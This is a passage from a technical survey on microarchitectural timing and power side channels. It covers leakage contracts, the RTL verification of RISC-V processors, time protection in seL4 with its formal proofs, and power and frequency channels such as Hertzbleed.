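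The third contract doesn't help a cryptographic program, which has to load its own key. Guarnieri and colleagues illustrate this with a variant of the Spectre program that reads from the array before the bounds check. The read is part of normal execution, so a defense that tracks only speculatively loaded data doesn't protect the value, and a later transient read can still leak it. None of the defenses they studied made ordinary constant-time code secure without further checks or barriers.

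### Proofs about open processors

These results hold for simplified models, which can omit small components that leak, such as the store buffer. Researchers therefore also work with the register-transfer-level (RTL) design, a cycle-by-cycle description of the circuit from which tools generate the hardware. Because commercial designs are usually secret, most of this research uses open-source RISC-V processors.

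Wang and colleagues (2023) built LeaVe, the first tool for verifying RTL designs against leakage contracts. Checking the definition directly requires four machines, two that run the ISA and two that run the hardware. Wang and colleagues proved that the ISA machines are unnecessary if the processor implements its ISA correctly, because one can compute the contract trace from the instructions that the hardware retires. Removing the ISA machines cut the proof time for Sodor, a small teaching processor, from 33.5 hours to less than two.

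LeaVe connects two copies of the circuit and starts with a long list of candidate statements. Most have the form "this register or wire has the same value in both copies." An automatic solver looks for a step that makes one of the candidates false. LeaVe discards that candidate and repeats the search until no step can make any remaining candidate false. The proof succeeds if the remaining candidates imply that both copies retire their instructions in the same cycles.

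For each processor, Wang and colleagues looked for the strongest contract that LeaVe could prove, out of a fixed set of options:

| Processor | What the contract exposes | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|
| DarkRISCV, two stages | The instructions that the program executes | 7 minutes |
| DarkRISCV, three stages | The same | 11 minutes |
| Sodor | Also the outcomes of branches | 1.6 hours |
| Ibex, default configuration | Also whether a divisor is 0 and whether memory accesses are aligned | 25 hours |
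| Ibex with a small added cache | As for the default, but full memory addresses instead of alignment | 23 hours |
| Ibex with a variable-time multiplier | As for the default, plus the operands of multiplications | 22 hours |

Some of these leaks are subtle. Sodor always predicts that a branch will not be taken, and loses time when it is wrong. LeaVe found that this leaks a branch's condition even when the branch's target is the next instruction. The program then executes the same sequence of instructions whether or not it takes the branch, but runs slower if it does. On Ibex, a division takes 1 cycle if the divisor is 0 and 37 otherwise, and the processor splits each unaligned memory access into two.

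LeaVe's proofs assume that the processor is functionally correct and that no exceptions or interrupts occur. The method doesn't support processors that retire several instructions per cycle, or contracts that cover mispredicted paths.

Out-of-order processors are much harder to verify. In *RTL Verification for Secure Speculation Using Contract Shadow Logic*, Tan, Yang and colleagues (2024) also recover the contract trace from the instructions that the hardware retires. They add monitoring circuits to do this and use a commercial model checker to search all possible programs. Their attacker sees the addresses on the memory bus as well as the retirement times. They completed proofs for Sodor and for secure versions of a toy out-of-order processor with four kinds of instruction and a four-entry reorder buffer. When they tried to verify the same designs with all four machines, they had no proof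 after seven days.

The method also found attacks on two larger open-source processors, Ridecore and BOOM. BOOM's design has 136,000 lines of Verilog, a hardware language. In the first attack on BOOM, a load with a misaligned address causes an exception, but the processor transiently passes the secret to another load, which uses it as an address. An earlier tool, UPEC, did not report this attack because its users have to name the causes of misspeculation in advance, and its developers had considered only mispredicted branches.

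Tan and colleagues then excluded programs with misaligned addresses and found attacks through illegal memory accesses and mispredicted branches. When they excluded these too, the search timed out after 24 hours, so they could not tell whether BOOM had further leaks. Proof time also grew exponentially with the size of the reorder buffer. Real out-of-order processors usually have reorder buffers with more than 100 entries, and none of the methods Tan and colleagues compared could fully verify a large out-of-order processor.

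### A proof that includes interrupts

LeaVe and the method of Tan and colleagues both assume functional correctness. Lau and colleagues developed Granite, a methodology for proving correctness and secrecy together in the proof assistant Rocq. They applied it to a four-stage pipelined processor with branch prediction, exceptions and interrupts.

Interrupts can also leak secrets through choices that a specification leaves open. An ISA often doesn't fix the instruction after which a processor handles an interrupt. A processor that handles an interrupt immediately only if a secret bit is 1 refines such a specification but reveals the bit. Granite's specification also leaves the timing open, but requires that it depend only on public information.

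To prove that secrets don't affect the timing, Lau and colleagues compare the processor with a shadow copy that runs on dummy data. The only real data the shadow copy receives are public inputs and the information that the contract exposes, such as branch outcomes and memory addresses. For example, if a multiplication may reveal only whether an operand is zero, the shadow copy uses zero for each operand that is zero and a fixed nonzero number for each one that isn't. If the shadow copy's timing always matches the real processor's, secrets cannot influence the timing beyond what the contract exposes.

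Trying to prove this revealed a gap in the contract, which at first exposed only memory addresses, branch conditions and whether a multiplication had a zero operand. A program can also write to registers that turn interrupts on and determine where the processor jumps when one occurs. If it writes a secret to them, the secret affects which instructions run next. Lau and colleagues could complete the proof only after adding these writes to the contract, and they note that earlier work on constant-time RISC-V software had missed this.

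They then compiled an existing implementation of the cipher Salsa20 with a standard compiler and checked the binary in less than a second with a verified analysis. The combined theorem is that the timing of this binary on this processor does not depend on the key, the message or any other data in memory. Nobody has to trust the compiler, because the analysis starts from its output. Nobody has to trust the contract either, because it is only an intermediate step in the proof.

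The theorem still relies on an unverified model of the memory system, in which response times may depend on addresses but not on the stored data. It also relies on about 200 lines of unverified code that translate the design into a standard hardware language. The processor supports only a single thread and a small part of RISC-V. Lau and colleagues confirmed that tools could turn the design into a circuit for a programmable chip, but did not test it as part of a complete system.

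### Deriving a contract from a design

LeaVe needs someone to propose a contract. Mohr, Guarnieri and Reineke generated contracts automatically in *Synthesizing Hardware-Software Leakage Contracts for RISC-V Open-Source Processors* (2024). They began with a large set of possible atoms, ran many test programs on Ibex and on a more complex processor, CVA6, and selected atoms that accounted for the differences an attacker could see. The resulting contracts included undocumented leaks, but they might be unsound because a finite set of tests can miss a leak.

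LeaSyn combines this search with LeaVe's proofs. Wang and colleagues (2025) used it to generate contracts for six open-source RISC-V processors, each in less than 48 hours. The contracts are provably sound for an attacker who sees when instructions retire, and considerably more precise than earlier ones for the same processors. But LeaSyn can only choose among the atoms its users supply. If they supply an atom that exposes the whole divisor but not one for the values 0 and 1, LeaSyn cannot produce the more precise contract for the fast-division processor.

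Other methods handle larger designs by checking a simpler property. According to Reineke, VeloCT scales to processors such as BOOM by looking for instructions that are safe to use with secret operands. It excludes all branches and memory instructions, even when their inputs are public, so its results are of limited use for ordinary programs.

### Testing when proof is out of reach

Outside researchers can't apply these methods to chips from Intel, AMD or Arm because the designs are secret. Reineke thinks the chips are probably also too complex for the manufacturers to verify this way. Researchers therefore test the chips instead. They look for a program and two inputs that produce the same contract trace, run the program on the chip with each input, and check whether an attacker could tell the runs apart. If so, the chip violates the contract.

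Scam-V uses an automatic solver to construct both the program and the inputs. It focuses on data caches and compares their final contents through TrustZone, a security feature of Arm processors. Its developers later concentrated the search on inputs that differ in additional information they suspected the chip of leaking. This led them to a vulnerability related to speculative execution in Arm's Cortex-A53.

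Revizor tests chips for violations of contracts that cover speculation. It treats the chip as a black box and can automatically rediscover Spectre and several later attacks. Many random tests are useless because they cause no speculation that affects the hidden state, or because the contract already distinguishes the two inputs. After Revizor's developers learned to avoid such tests, they found several previously unknown leaks in Intel and AMD processors. Another group applied the same approach to exceptions. They started with a simple contract, extended it whenever a test revealed an unexpected leak, and found three more vulnerabilities.

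Testers of a finished chip can detect only what they can measure, and they approximate the attacker with established techniques such as prime-and-probe. Researchers who have the RTL can observe much more. In *Coverage-Guided Pre-Silicon Fuzzing of Open-Source Processors based on Leakage Contracts*, Geier, Hajipour and Reineke (2025) simulated two copies of a processor with different secrets, tracked where their hidden states diverged, and used this to choose which test programs to modify next. They tested BOOM and Rocket, a simpler in-order processor. On BOOM, they found contract violations faster when they covered more of these divergences.

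Neither kind of testing can prove that a processor satisfies a contract, but testing can show that a processor violates one, even if the processor is far too large for any current proof.

### What manufacturers already promise

Arm, Intel and the developers of RISC-V have started to add some timing guarantees to their instruction sets. Intel's counterpart to Arm's DIT is DOIT (data operand independent timing), which software also has to turn on with a mode bit. RISC-V's Zkt extension has no such bit. A processor that supports Zkt must always execute certain instructions in a time that doesn't depend on their data.

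This lets cryptographers follow their third rule, which forbids secret operands in variable-time instructions, without having to guess which instructions are safe or measure them on every chip. The promises can also affect more than arithmetic. On Apple's M3, turning on DIT disables the prefetcher that GoFetch exploits, but on the M1 and M2 it does not.

Reineke explains why these promises can't be turned into leakage contracts just by omitting the data operands of each instruction on the manufacturer's list and exposing all operands of every other instruction. The instruction sets still allow timing to vary because of speculative execution, so a secret that a program handles only with listed instructions could leak on a mispredicted path. A contract would at least have to specify which transient instructions can occur and what they expose. Reineke regards how to formulate these guarantees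 exactly as an open research question.

The guarantees about operands under DOIT and Zkt are also narrow, because an instruction's timing may still depend on memory addresses, fixed values in the instruction, and the instruction's encoding.

### Would manufacturers accept a contract?

Manufacturers may object to a contract that binds processors they have not yet designed. But the contract leaves them some freedom, because it restricts what timing may depend on without fixing any durations. If it lets the timing of division depend on whether the divisor is 0 or 1, for example, a manufacturer can still speed up division or remove a shortcut for those divisors without violating the contract.

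Granite provides some evidence that one contract can fit different designs. Its specification doesn't fix how long an instruction takes or when the processor handles an interrupt. Lau and colleagues added branch prediction to their processor in less than a day without changing the specification. They also verified a three-stage processor with a different organization against essentially the same specification, though this needed a very different proof. Both processors are tiny compared with commercial ones, so the evidence is limited.

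A manufacturer could also allow for future optimizations by choosing a weaker contract. For example, a later divider that finishes early whenever the divisor is a power of two would violate a contract that exposes only whether the divisor is 0 or 1, but not one that exposes the whole divisor. However, under the weaker contract programmers would have to keep secrets out of divisors even on processors where most secret divisors would be safe. Mode bits are another compromise, since the processor has to disable an optimization only while software has protection turned on.

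These replies do not remove the conflict for optimizations that react to data, such as Apple's prefetcher. A manufacturer that promises constant-time behavior must omit such a prefetcher or provide a way to turn it off. Manufacturers also cannot currently prove that a fast out-of-order processor has this behavior. Reineke suggests designing processors to satisfy a contract by construction, but methods for doing this do not yet exist.

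## Removing timing channels from seL4: time protection

A leakage contract describes what a processor leaks, so that programmers can keep that information from depending on secrets. An operating system can instead prevent many leaks by keeping programs from sharing the hidden hardware state through which they occur. Ge and colleagues proposed that operating systems do this for all programs. They called the idea time protection, by analogy with memory protection, and built it into an experimental version of seL4.

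Time protection doesn't depend on the cooperation of the programs it separates, which matters for confinement because a malicious program will not follow the rules for constant-time code. The kernel assigns programs to security domains, which correspond to the partitions in seL4's confidentiality theorem. It keeps the domains apart by giving each one its own share of a hardware component, or by letting them take turns and resetting the component in between. Resetting doesn't help with a cache that two cores use at the same time, and the components inside a core are usually too small to divide.

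### Dividing a cache by color

Cache coloring, which Cock and colleagues had already tried on seL4, divides the larger caches without special hardware. The physical address of a piece of data determines its place in the cache, and the kernel chooses which physical memory each domain receives. Memory comes in pages, and all pages that compete for the same places have the same color. For a cache of size S in which each place holds w lines, and pages of size P,

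```
number of colors  =  S / (w × P)
```

The Arm processor that Ge and colleagues used has a 1 MiB second-level cache with 16 lines per place, which gives 16 colors with the usual 4 KiB pages. If one domain receives only pages of eight colors and another only pages of the other eight, neither can displace the other's data from this cache. The first-level data cache of their Intel processor holds 32 KiB with 8 lines per place, so it has only one color and the kernel cannot divide it. First-level caches also generally use virtual addresses, which the kernel doesn't control.

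### Five requirements

Coloring the memory of ordinary programs still leaves several channels open. Ge and colleagues therefore set out five requirements for an operating system:

1. When domains take turns on a core, flush the hidden state inside the core at each switch.
2. Give each domain its own copy of the kernel's code and stack, and of as much of the kernel's global data as possible.
3. Make access to the remaining shared kernel data deterministic enough that it cannot carry a signal.
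4. Make each flush take as long as the slowest possible flush.
5. Disable all interrupts except the timer's, or divide them between the domains.

The second requirement exists because domains with separate colors still call the same kernel. In one experiment, the sender transmitted one of four symbols by making one of three system calls or none. The receiver counted misses in the parts of the cache that the kernel's code used. The channel carried 0.79 bits per symbol, or 395 bits per second.

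To close this channel, Ge and colleagues added an operation that copies the kernel. The first program to run after startup sorts the free memory into pools of different colors, copies the kernel into each pool, starts a program in each and then exits. This first program contains the security policy, so the same kernel can be used with any policy without a new proof. Separate kernels reduced the leak to 0.0006 bits per symbol.

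All the kernels still share a few items, such as the scheduler's queues and the interrupt table. At each switch, the kernel reads all of these into the cache, so they should always be there for the next domain.

Flushing can itself reveal information. Before a processor clears a data cache, it has to write modified lines back to memory, so the flush takes longer if the previous domain modified more lines. On the Arm processor, a sender could convey about 1.4 bits per symbol this way. The kernel therefore waits until a fixed time after the timer interrupt before it starts the next domain. Ge and colleagues set this time to 58.8 microseconds on the Intel processor and 62.5 on the Arm.

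One domain can signal another by arranging for interrupts to arrive during the other's time slice. In a test with 10-millisecond slices, the sender set a timer to go off shortly after the receiver's slice began. The receiver then recorded two uninterrupted stretches, of about 0.5 and 9.5 milliseconds. When the kernel blocked interrupts that belonged to other domains, the receiver always ran uninterrupted for the full 10 milliseconds.

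### Measurements on x86 and Arm

Ge and colleagues tested six hardware components on an Intel Haswell Core i7-4700 and an Arm Cortex-A9, using prime-and-probe attacks and similar methods. They estimated how much a receiver learns on average from each symbol, in thousandths of a bit. They also shuffled the measurements among the symbols 100 times to find how large an estimate chance alone could produce. The table gives this noise limit in brackets.

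| Component | x86, unprotected | x86, time protection | Arm, unprotected | Arm, time protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-level data cache | 4,000 | 0.6 (0.6) | 2,000 | 30.2 (39.7) |
| First-level instruction cache | 300 | 0.8 (0.5) | 2,500 | 4.9 (5.2) |
| TLB | 2,300 | 16.8 (23.9) | 600 | 1.9 (2.2) |
| Branch target predictor | 1,500 | 0.4 (0.4) | 7.5 | 62.2 (73.5) |
| Branch history predictor | 1,000 | 0.0 (0.0) | 1,000 | 0.2 (54.4) |
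| Second-level cache | 2,700 | 50.5 (3.7) | 1,900 | 1.4 (1.4) |

Most of the leaks fell to the noise limit or below. The leak through the instruction cache on x86 slightly exceeded its limit, but Ge and colleagues treat anything below one thousandth of a bit as negligible. The data cannot show whether protection helped for the branch target predictor on Arm, because the unprotected leak was only 7.5 and the later test could have missed a leak several times that size.

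The second-level cache on x86 still leaked about 50 thousandths of a bit per symbol, which would be about 25 bits per second at one symbol every 2 milliseconds, the rate in the kernel experiment. Ge and colleagues attribute this leak to the data prefetcher, which loads data that it predicts a program will need. When they turned the prefetcher off, the leak fell to 6.4 thousandths of a bit per symbol, still a little above the noise limit of 4.1.

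They also repeated a known attack from one core on another. The victim decrypted a file with the encryption program GnuPG, which computed powers by squaring and multiplying. The attacker could read the key from the intervals between squarings, which were longer for a 1 bit than for a 0 bit. After the kernel colored the shared cache, the attacker no longer saw any of the victim's activity.

Time protection made switching between domains slower, but much less so than flushing every cache would have. On x86, a switch took less than 1 microsecond without protection, 30 with it, and 271 with a full flush. Switches happen only every few milliseconds, so the effect on whole programs was small. Ge and colleagues ran selected programs from a benchmark suite next to an attacker, giving the programs half of the cache and using 10-millisecond time slices. The programs ran 0.1% to 5.5% slower on x86.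 On Arm, one ran 0.3% slower and another ran 2% faster, because coloring also stopped the attacker from displacing its data. Sending messages between programs became 13% to 15% slower on Arm but hardly changed on x86.

### What the hardware did not allow

The x86 processor had no usable instruction to flush only its first-level caches, so the kernel had to displace their contents by reading through a buffer as large as the data cache and following a chain of jumps as large as the instruction cache. Whether this displaces everything depends on the processor's cache replacement policy, which Intel does not publish.

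The prefetcher was a harder problem. Sison reports in *Two interfaces for seL4 kernel verification*, a July 2026 talk abstract, that the x86 and Arm processors in this work had no way to flush many of the components inside the core. Some of these components could not be turned off either, which made some channels impossible to close. Ge and colleagues called for a new agreement between hardware and software that would let the operating system divide or reset all hidden state that affects timing.

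This agreement would require less detail from a manufacturer than a leakage contract. A leakage contract for a cache has to state what each instruction reveals through it. For time protection, the kernel's developers only need to know how to divide or clear the cache.

### An instruction that resets the core

Researchers could add the missing mechanisms to an open-source RISC-V processor. Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues (2022), in *Systematic Prevention of On-Core Timing Channels by Full Temporal Partitioning*, used CVA6, a core that executes instructions in order. They first tried to clear its hidden state with ordinary instructions, which was slow and left some channels open. They then added an instruction called `fence.t`, for the kernel to execute at each switch, and built three versions of it:

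| Version | What it clears |
|---|---|
| Basic flush | First-level caches, TLBs and branch predictors |
| Full flush | Also the small circuits that choose which entry to replace or which memory request to serve next |
| Microreset | Everything in the core that the ISA does not require it to keep |

The basic flush and the full flush depend on a list of components that might leak. Wistoff and colleagues found the extra circuits for the full flush only after analyzing the security of the basic one. A designer could miss others, which would leak without causing any wrong result. For Microreset, the designer instead lists what to keep, which on CVA6 was the registers visible to programs, the control registers, the address of the next instruction and the circuit that carries out the reset. If the designer leaves something off this list, the processor loses data that programs need, and ordinary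 tests can reveal the mistake.

During a Microreset, the processor saves the address of the next instruction, writes modified cache lines back to memory and waits for unfinished transfers. It then overwrites the cache memories line by line and clears the remaining storage elements in the core all at once. The `fence.t` instruction does not finish until a number of cycles set by the kernel has passed since the timer interrupt.

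Wistoff and colleagues found Microreset the most effective of the three versions. Buckley and colleagues report that `fence.t` eliminated all known microarchitectural timing channels on this processor. It took about 3,000 cycles per switch if the data cache passed every write to memory immediately, and about 21,000 if the cache held modified data. With a thousand switches per second at 1 GHz, the overhead was 0.3% and 2.1% respectively. The extra circuits enlarged the design by 0.13%, though Buckley and colleagues give 0.4%.

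CVA6 is a simple core, and the measurements come from a version running at 50 MHz on a programmable chip. Out-of-order processors often keep visible and temporary values in the same set of registers. Wistoff and colleagues expect this to make separating what to keep from what to clear harder but still feasible.

### Reasoning about time without knowing durations

In 2011, seL4's verifiers thought it was infeasible to prove that the kernel has no timing channels. Heiser and colleagues still accept that nobody can reason formally about exact durations on modern processors, but they changed their view of the proof because they realized that it doesn't require exact durations.

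The proof has to show that a domain's timing is the same in two runs that differ only in another domain's secret. Heiser and colleagues add a clock to the model and let it advance by an amount that depends on the hidden hardware state:

```
clock after a step  =  clock before  +  f(hidden state that the step depends on)
```

The proof can leave f unspecified as long as f is deterministic, meaning that the same state always gives the same duration. If the secret cannot affect the hidden state that a step depends on, the step takes the same time in both runs. The proof therefore only has to show that the kernel correctly divides or resets this state, which it can do with the methods researchers already use for storage channels.

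Heiser and colleagues sketch the argument for a domain called Lo, which should learn nothing about a domain called Hi:

- An ordinary instruction of Lo depends on the parts of the caches that hold its code and data. Hi cannot change Lo's colors in the large caches, and the kernel has flushed the first-level caches since Hi last ran.
- A system call by Lo also depends on the kernel's code and data. Lo has its own copy of the kernel, and the kernel accesses any shared data in a way that does not depend on Hi.
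- The duration of a switch from Hi to Lo does depend on Hi, for example through the number of modified cache lines. The kernel hides this by waiting until a fixed time before it starts Lo.

For the third case, the kernel needs upper limits on how late the timer interrupt can arrive and how long the flushes and the switch can take. It adds these limits to the time at which the interrupt should have occurred and waits until the resulting time. A proof that the kernel waits correctly only has to compare clock values. The limits come from a separate analysis, and if one is too low, a slow switch can overrun the fixed time and reveal something about Hi.

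The argument also assumes that the hardware's mechanisms work correctly and cover all the hidden state that influences timing. This resembles the published seL4 assumption that the hardware model includes all relevant information channels, which the seL4 Foundation says is false. The new assumption is easier to meet because the model doesn't have to describe each component. An unknown predictor inside the core does no harm if the reset clears it. But if the reset misses it, as with the prefetcher on x86, f depends on something outside the model and the conclusion does not hold for the real machine.

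### A proof for a generic operating system

In *Formalising the Prevention of Microarchitectural Timing Channels by Operating Systems*, Sison, Buckley and colleagues turned this sketch into a theorem in Isabelle/HOL, with about 7,900 lines of proof. Their model treats all the hidden state inside the core as one component, which the kernel flushes, and state outside the core as another, which the kernel divides between domains. The model leaves open which system calls the operating system offers and which processor it runs on.

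Simply adding caches and a clock to seL4's 2013 theorem would not work. In that theorem, if the policy lets one domain send to another, the receiver is allowed to learn everything the sender can observe. Once the model includes hidden state, that would include the sender's cache contents and exact timing. For example, a browser that holds passwords might reach the network only through an encryption program. The encryption program has to send encrypted messages to the network driver, but the driver should not be allowed to learn from the cache which key the program used.

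Sison and colleagues therefore specify exactly what the running domain may send to an observer u. Let s and t be two reachable states, and s′ and t′ the states after one step:

```
if    s and t agree on the scheduler's data and on what u can observe,
and   s and t agree on what the running domain may send to u,
then  s′ and t′ agree on what u can observe
```

The information that the running domain may send can include the contents of a message, but never cache contents or the time. The length of a step depends on the observer. If a domain computes for a while and then sends u a message, u sees the whole computation as one step, because u should not learn how many instructions it took.

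The theorem is that this property holds for every domain if the operating system and hardware meet the model's conditions. The operating system's developers have to prove that each system call passes on only permitted information, show or assume that the hardware can flush and divide its hidden state, and establish the upper limits on time. Sison and colleagues applied the model to a small example with two system calls and confirmed that the conditions can be met. They expected that a version of seL4 with time protection could also meet them, but did not prove this.

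### Touched addresses

To connect this result to seL4, researchers need to know how running the kernel affects the caches. That depends on the exact sequence of memory accesses, which is unavailable because the C compiler may reorder accesses and an out-of-order processor may reorder them again. It also depends on the caches' replacement rules, which are unpublished.

Buckley and colleagues replace the sequence with a set of touched addresses, which contains every address that the kernel might access while it works for a domain. If the set is {1, 2}, the kernel may read 1 and then write 2, read 2 five times, or do anything else that involves only these two addresses. The proof has to hold for all such sequences. It can safely include too many addresses, for instance a whole table when the kernel reads only one entry, as long as they all belong to the running domain:

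```
physical addresses of the touched set  ⊆  memory of the running domain
```

Which of the sequences occurs must depend only on hidden state that the running domain can observe. Otherwise, the order in which a domain accesses its own memory could encode another domain's secret.

Refinement does not preserve secrecy in general, but it does preserve the condition on the touched set, because that condition concerns single runs. In each more detailed description of the kernel, the accessed addresses must be among those predicted in the abstract specification. If the C code accesses an address that the specification left out, the verifiers have to add the address and prove the security theorem again.

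Buckley and colleagues model the caches and the clock separately, because seL4's existing proofs are more than a million lines long and cover neither. They proved that if seL4's abstract specification satisfies the confidentiality property with touched addresses included, obeys the condition above and switches domains correctly, then the system combining the two models satisfies a version of confidentiality that covers hidden state and time.

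Buckley and colleagues found a mistake in Ge and colleagues' earlier design, in which the kernel read its shared data into the cache at each switch to put the cache into a known state. Ordinary reads cannot guarantee that state, because the result depends on which lines the cache replaces. Measurements had not revealed the problem. Buckley and colleagues avoided it by using the scheduler from the 2013 proof, which runs domains in a fixed order. Nearly all the shared data can then be divided among the domains, and the kernel always accesses the small remainder in the same way.

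They also made the kernel simpler and so easier to verify. For example, it now creates its copies at startup from a fixed configuration. They tested this version on CVA6 with a sender that either made a certain system call or did nothing. When the sender and receiver shared a kernel, the receiver learned 9.6 thousandths of a bit per symbol. With separate kernels, the estimate was 0.1 thousandths, equal to the noise limit.

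### The state of the seL4 proofs in 2026

As of September 2026, nobody has finished proving that seL4 itself provides time protection. Sison (2026), in *Where are we with Time Protection?*, described the remaining work at that month's seL4 Summit. The researchers want to prove time protection for the abstract specification on 64-bit RISC-V, extend refinement to cover it, and derive the result for the C code. These proofs would cover systems in which domains cannot communicate at all. The researchers plan to follow the same steps later for one-way communication.

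Their first plan was to add each address to a "touched set" in the kernel's state when the specification accessed it. The plan failed because every read then changed the state, and many of seL4's existing proofs rely on reads changing nothing, which lets a verifier ignore or reorder them. Buckley and colleagues had expected this and developed tools to show that certain operations changed only the touched set. Sison still counted about 685 breakages after the team had repaired others, with roughly 245 in the proofs of basic invariants, 94 in those about access control and 346 in those about information flow. More would have followed at the lower levels, where the kernel accesses addresses that do not appear in the abstract specification.

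Under the new plan, each domain's set of addresses is fixed in advance. The researchers want to prove that the references in a domain's kernel objects never point outside its set. Because reading memory no longer changes the set, the old proofs can stay as they are. At the C level, checks test whether each accessed address is in the set, and the researchers have to show by refinement that these checks always succeed. They are still proving the invariant about references for the abstract specification, but have otherwise connected that specification to the separate model of caches and time.

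### Sending data in one direction

Complete isolation is too restrictive for many systems. A policy might let domain S send data to domain T while forbidding any flow back. The fastest way to do this would be a region of shared memory that S can write and T can only read. T's reads change nothing in a model without caches, but on a real processor they can evict lines from the second-level cache, and S can detect this because its next accesses take longer.

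Sison reports that Varun Sethu tested several solutions on seL4 in a 2025 thesis. In one, the kernel copies the data between separate buffers when it switches domains. This removed the measured channel but added about 19% to 34% overhead per page. Another reserves some cache colors for the shared memory and tries to reset them by reading data into the cache. This wastes cache space on processors with only 16 colors, and it still leaked when the buffer had more lines than a single cache set could hold. Verifying it would also be infeasible without knowing the cache's replacement rule.

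The team has therefore moved to a RISC-V platform called Cheshire, based on CVA6. Its last-level cache lets the kernel choose the size of each domain's share and flush one share without flushing the others. In September 2026, the researchers were adding the waiting time that such a flush requires, and they had not yet verified this form of communication.

Notifications, which are short signals between domains, have a similar problem. When domain A notifies domain B, the kernel writes to B's memory, and the time this takes can reveal to A what B has in the cache. Making every notification take the same time would hide this, but the addresses the kernel writes to can also depend on B's secrets and leave traces in the first-level cache. Buckley and colleagues expect seL4 to need a separate kind of notification for domains that must not learn about each other.

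### What time protection leaves out

The proofs assume a single processor core, partly because the verification of seL4 for several cores is unfinished. Domains also must not share a core through hyperthreading, which runs two programs on one core at once. Heiser and colleagues call such sharing fundamentally insecure because no mainstream processor lets the operating system divide a core's hidden state between the two programs.

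With several cores, the connections between the cores and memory would also provide a timing channel. A sender on one core can use much of the bandwidth to signal a 1 and little to signal a 0, while a receiver on another core measures how much is left. Coloring and flushing don't help because this channel doesn't depend on caches. Intel offers a way to limit each core's bandwidth, but Ge and colleagues note that the limits are only approximate and do not close the channel. Memory controllers, which can also hold state that affects timing, are outside the proofs too.

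Time protection also doesn't stop a program from revealing a secret through when it sends a message, if the program's running time depends on that secret. The kernel can delay the message, as it did with OpenSSL's replies, but the system's designer has to choose a delay long enough for every secret. Programs in the same domain can still leak information to each other, because the policy treats the domain as one unit.

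Finally, Buckley and colleagues exclude physical channels such as power consumption, temperature, sound and electromagnetic radiation.

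## Power, clock frequency and memory faults: can the list of channels be completed?

Two discoveries make it look less safe to exclude power consumption from a proof, as Buckley and colleagues do, even when attackers cannot touch the machine. A processor's power consumption can change how long a program takes, so someone far away can measure it by timing the program. And a program that only reads its own memory can change data in memory that belongs to someone else.

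### Reading a key from power consumption

A logic gate draws most of its power when its output switches between 0 and 1. Storing a new value in a register therefore takes more power if more bits change. If the register held x₀ and receives x₁, the bits that change are those where x₀ XOR x₁ is 1.

Constant-time code does not prevent this. Its selection mask is all ones or all zeros, depending on a secret bit. If a 32-bit register holds 0, writing the mask to it flips either all 32 bits or none, although the program executes the same instructions in the same number of cycles.

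*Side Channel Secure Software* (Bloem, Hadzic and colleagues, 2025) outlines the usual attack, which recovers a key one byte at a time. The attacker measures the device's power while it encrypts many known messages. For each of the 256 possible values of the first key byte, the attacker predicts how much power some step would take, then checks which predictions correlate best with the measurements. A 16-byte key takes 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, compared with 2¹²⁸ for trying every key. An antenna near the chip can replace the power probe. In 2024, Thomas Roche of the company NinjaLab used the electromagnetic radiation from a YubiKey 5, a small device for logging in, to attack it.

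The common defense splits each secret into random shares that the program never combines, as in the code that GCC had rearranged. But the processor may combine them on its own. Suppose a secret y consists of the shares y₀ and y₁, and a program executes two instructions:

```
u1 = x0 AND y0
u3 = x0 AND y1
```

A simple processor copies the operands of each instruction into hidden registers before it computes the result. One of these registers holds y₀ during the first instruction and y₁ during the second. The bits that switch are those set in y₀ XOR y₁, which is the secret.

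Bloem and colleagues found that on Ibex, an instruction that loads a constant into a register can also trigger an XOR. This happens when some of the constant's bits match the code for "XOR register 1 with register 2". The arithmetic unit performs the XOR, and the processor ignores the result. If the two registers hold the shares of a secret, the XOR reassembles the secret.

### Contracts for power

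Bloem, Gigerl and colleagues (2022) extended leakage contracts to power, so that programmers could avoid such leaks without studying the circuit. The entry for addition in one of their examples looks roughly like this:

```
ADD(src1, src2, dest):
    t1 = register[src1]
    t2 = register[src2]
    leak(t1, old_src1)
    leak(t2, old_src2)
    old_src1 = t1
    old_src2 = t2
    register[dest] = t1 + t2
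```

The variables old_src1 and old_src2 stand for the hidden operand registers, which aren't in the ISA. Each leak statement lets the attacker learn something about two values together. A tool then runs the program on the contract and checks whether anything that leaks correlates with a secret. A programmer can make the program pass by separating instructions that use shares of the same secret.

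Earlier models of this kind were built from measurements, so they could miss leaks. In *Power Contracts*, Bloem and colleagues instead proved that their contract for Ibex covers every leak in a model of its netlist, the list of the chip's gates and their connections. They called such a contract a "provably complete" model.

Two members of the group later described those contracts as "inherently incomplete". Haring, Hadžić and Bloem, in *Closing the Gap* (2024), pointed out that the contracts ignored glitches, which occur because signals reach a gate at slightly different times. If both inputs of an XOR gate change from 0 to 1, its output should stay 0. But if one input changes first, the output briefly becomes 1, and the extra switching uses power. Haring and colleagues added glitches to the model and tested programs written for contracts without them. Every program failed and had to be modified.

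Verifying Ibex against the new contract took 12.1 hours. After that, checking small programs took seconds, and checking a protected component of the AES cipher, with 3,196 instructions, took 15.5 minutes. The earlier tool took 35.5 hours for the processor, even without accounting for glitches.

The two descriptions, complete and incomplete, are compatible. The 2022 contract covered every leak that its model of the gates could represent, but that model left out glitches. The 2024 model leaves out the distances between wires, so a proof based on it can't cover effects that depend on them. The attacker in these models can repeat a measurement forever without noise, which no real attacker can do. But it can combine only a limited number of signals, whereas a real power probe picks up many at once.

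### How power becomes time

Modern processors adjust their clock frequency while they run. If they draw too much power, they slow down. In 2022, Wang, Paccagnella and colleagues, in *Hertzbleed*, showed that this adjustment can reveal secrets. The data that a program processes affect the power it draws, the power affects the frequency, and the frequency affects how long the program takes:

```
time in seconds  =  number of cycles / frequency
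```

Constant-time code keeps the number of cycles the same. Suppose a computation takes 3 billion cycles for any key. At 3.00 GHz it takes 1 second, but if a different key makes the processor run at 2.99 GHz, it takes about 3 milliseconds longer. A program may even run at one frequency when it adds 2022 and 23823 and at another when it adds 2022 and 24436. According to Wang and Paccagnella, these variations appear over milliseconds, which is slow enough to observe remotely.

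The researchers used the effect to attack SIKE, an encryption scheme designed to resist quantum computers. They sent chosen encrypted messages to a computer that held the key. One bit of the key determined whether many thousands of the computer's operations used a lot of power or very little. By timing the responses, they recovered the full key from constant-time implementations.

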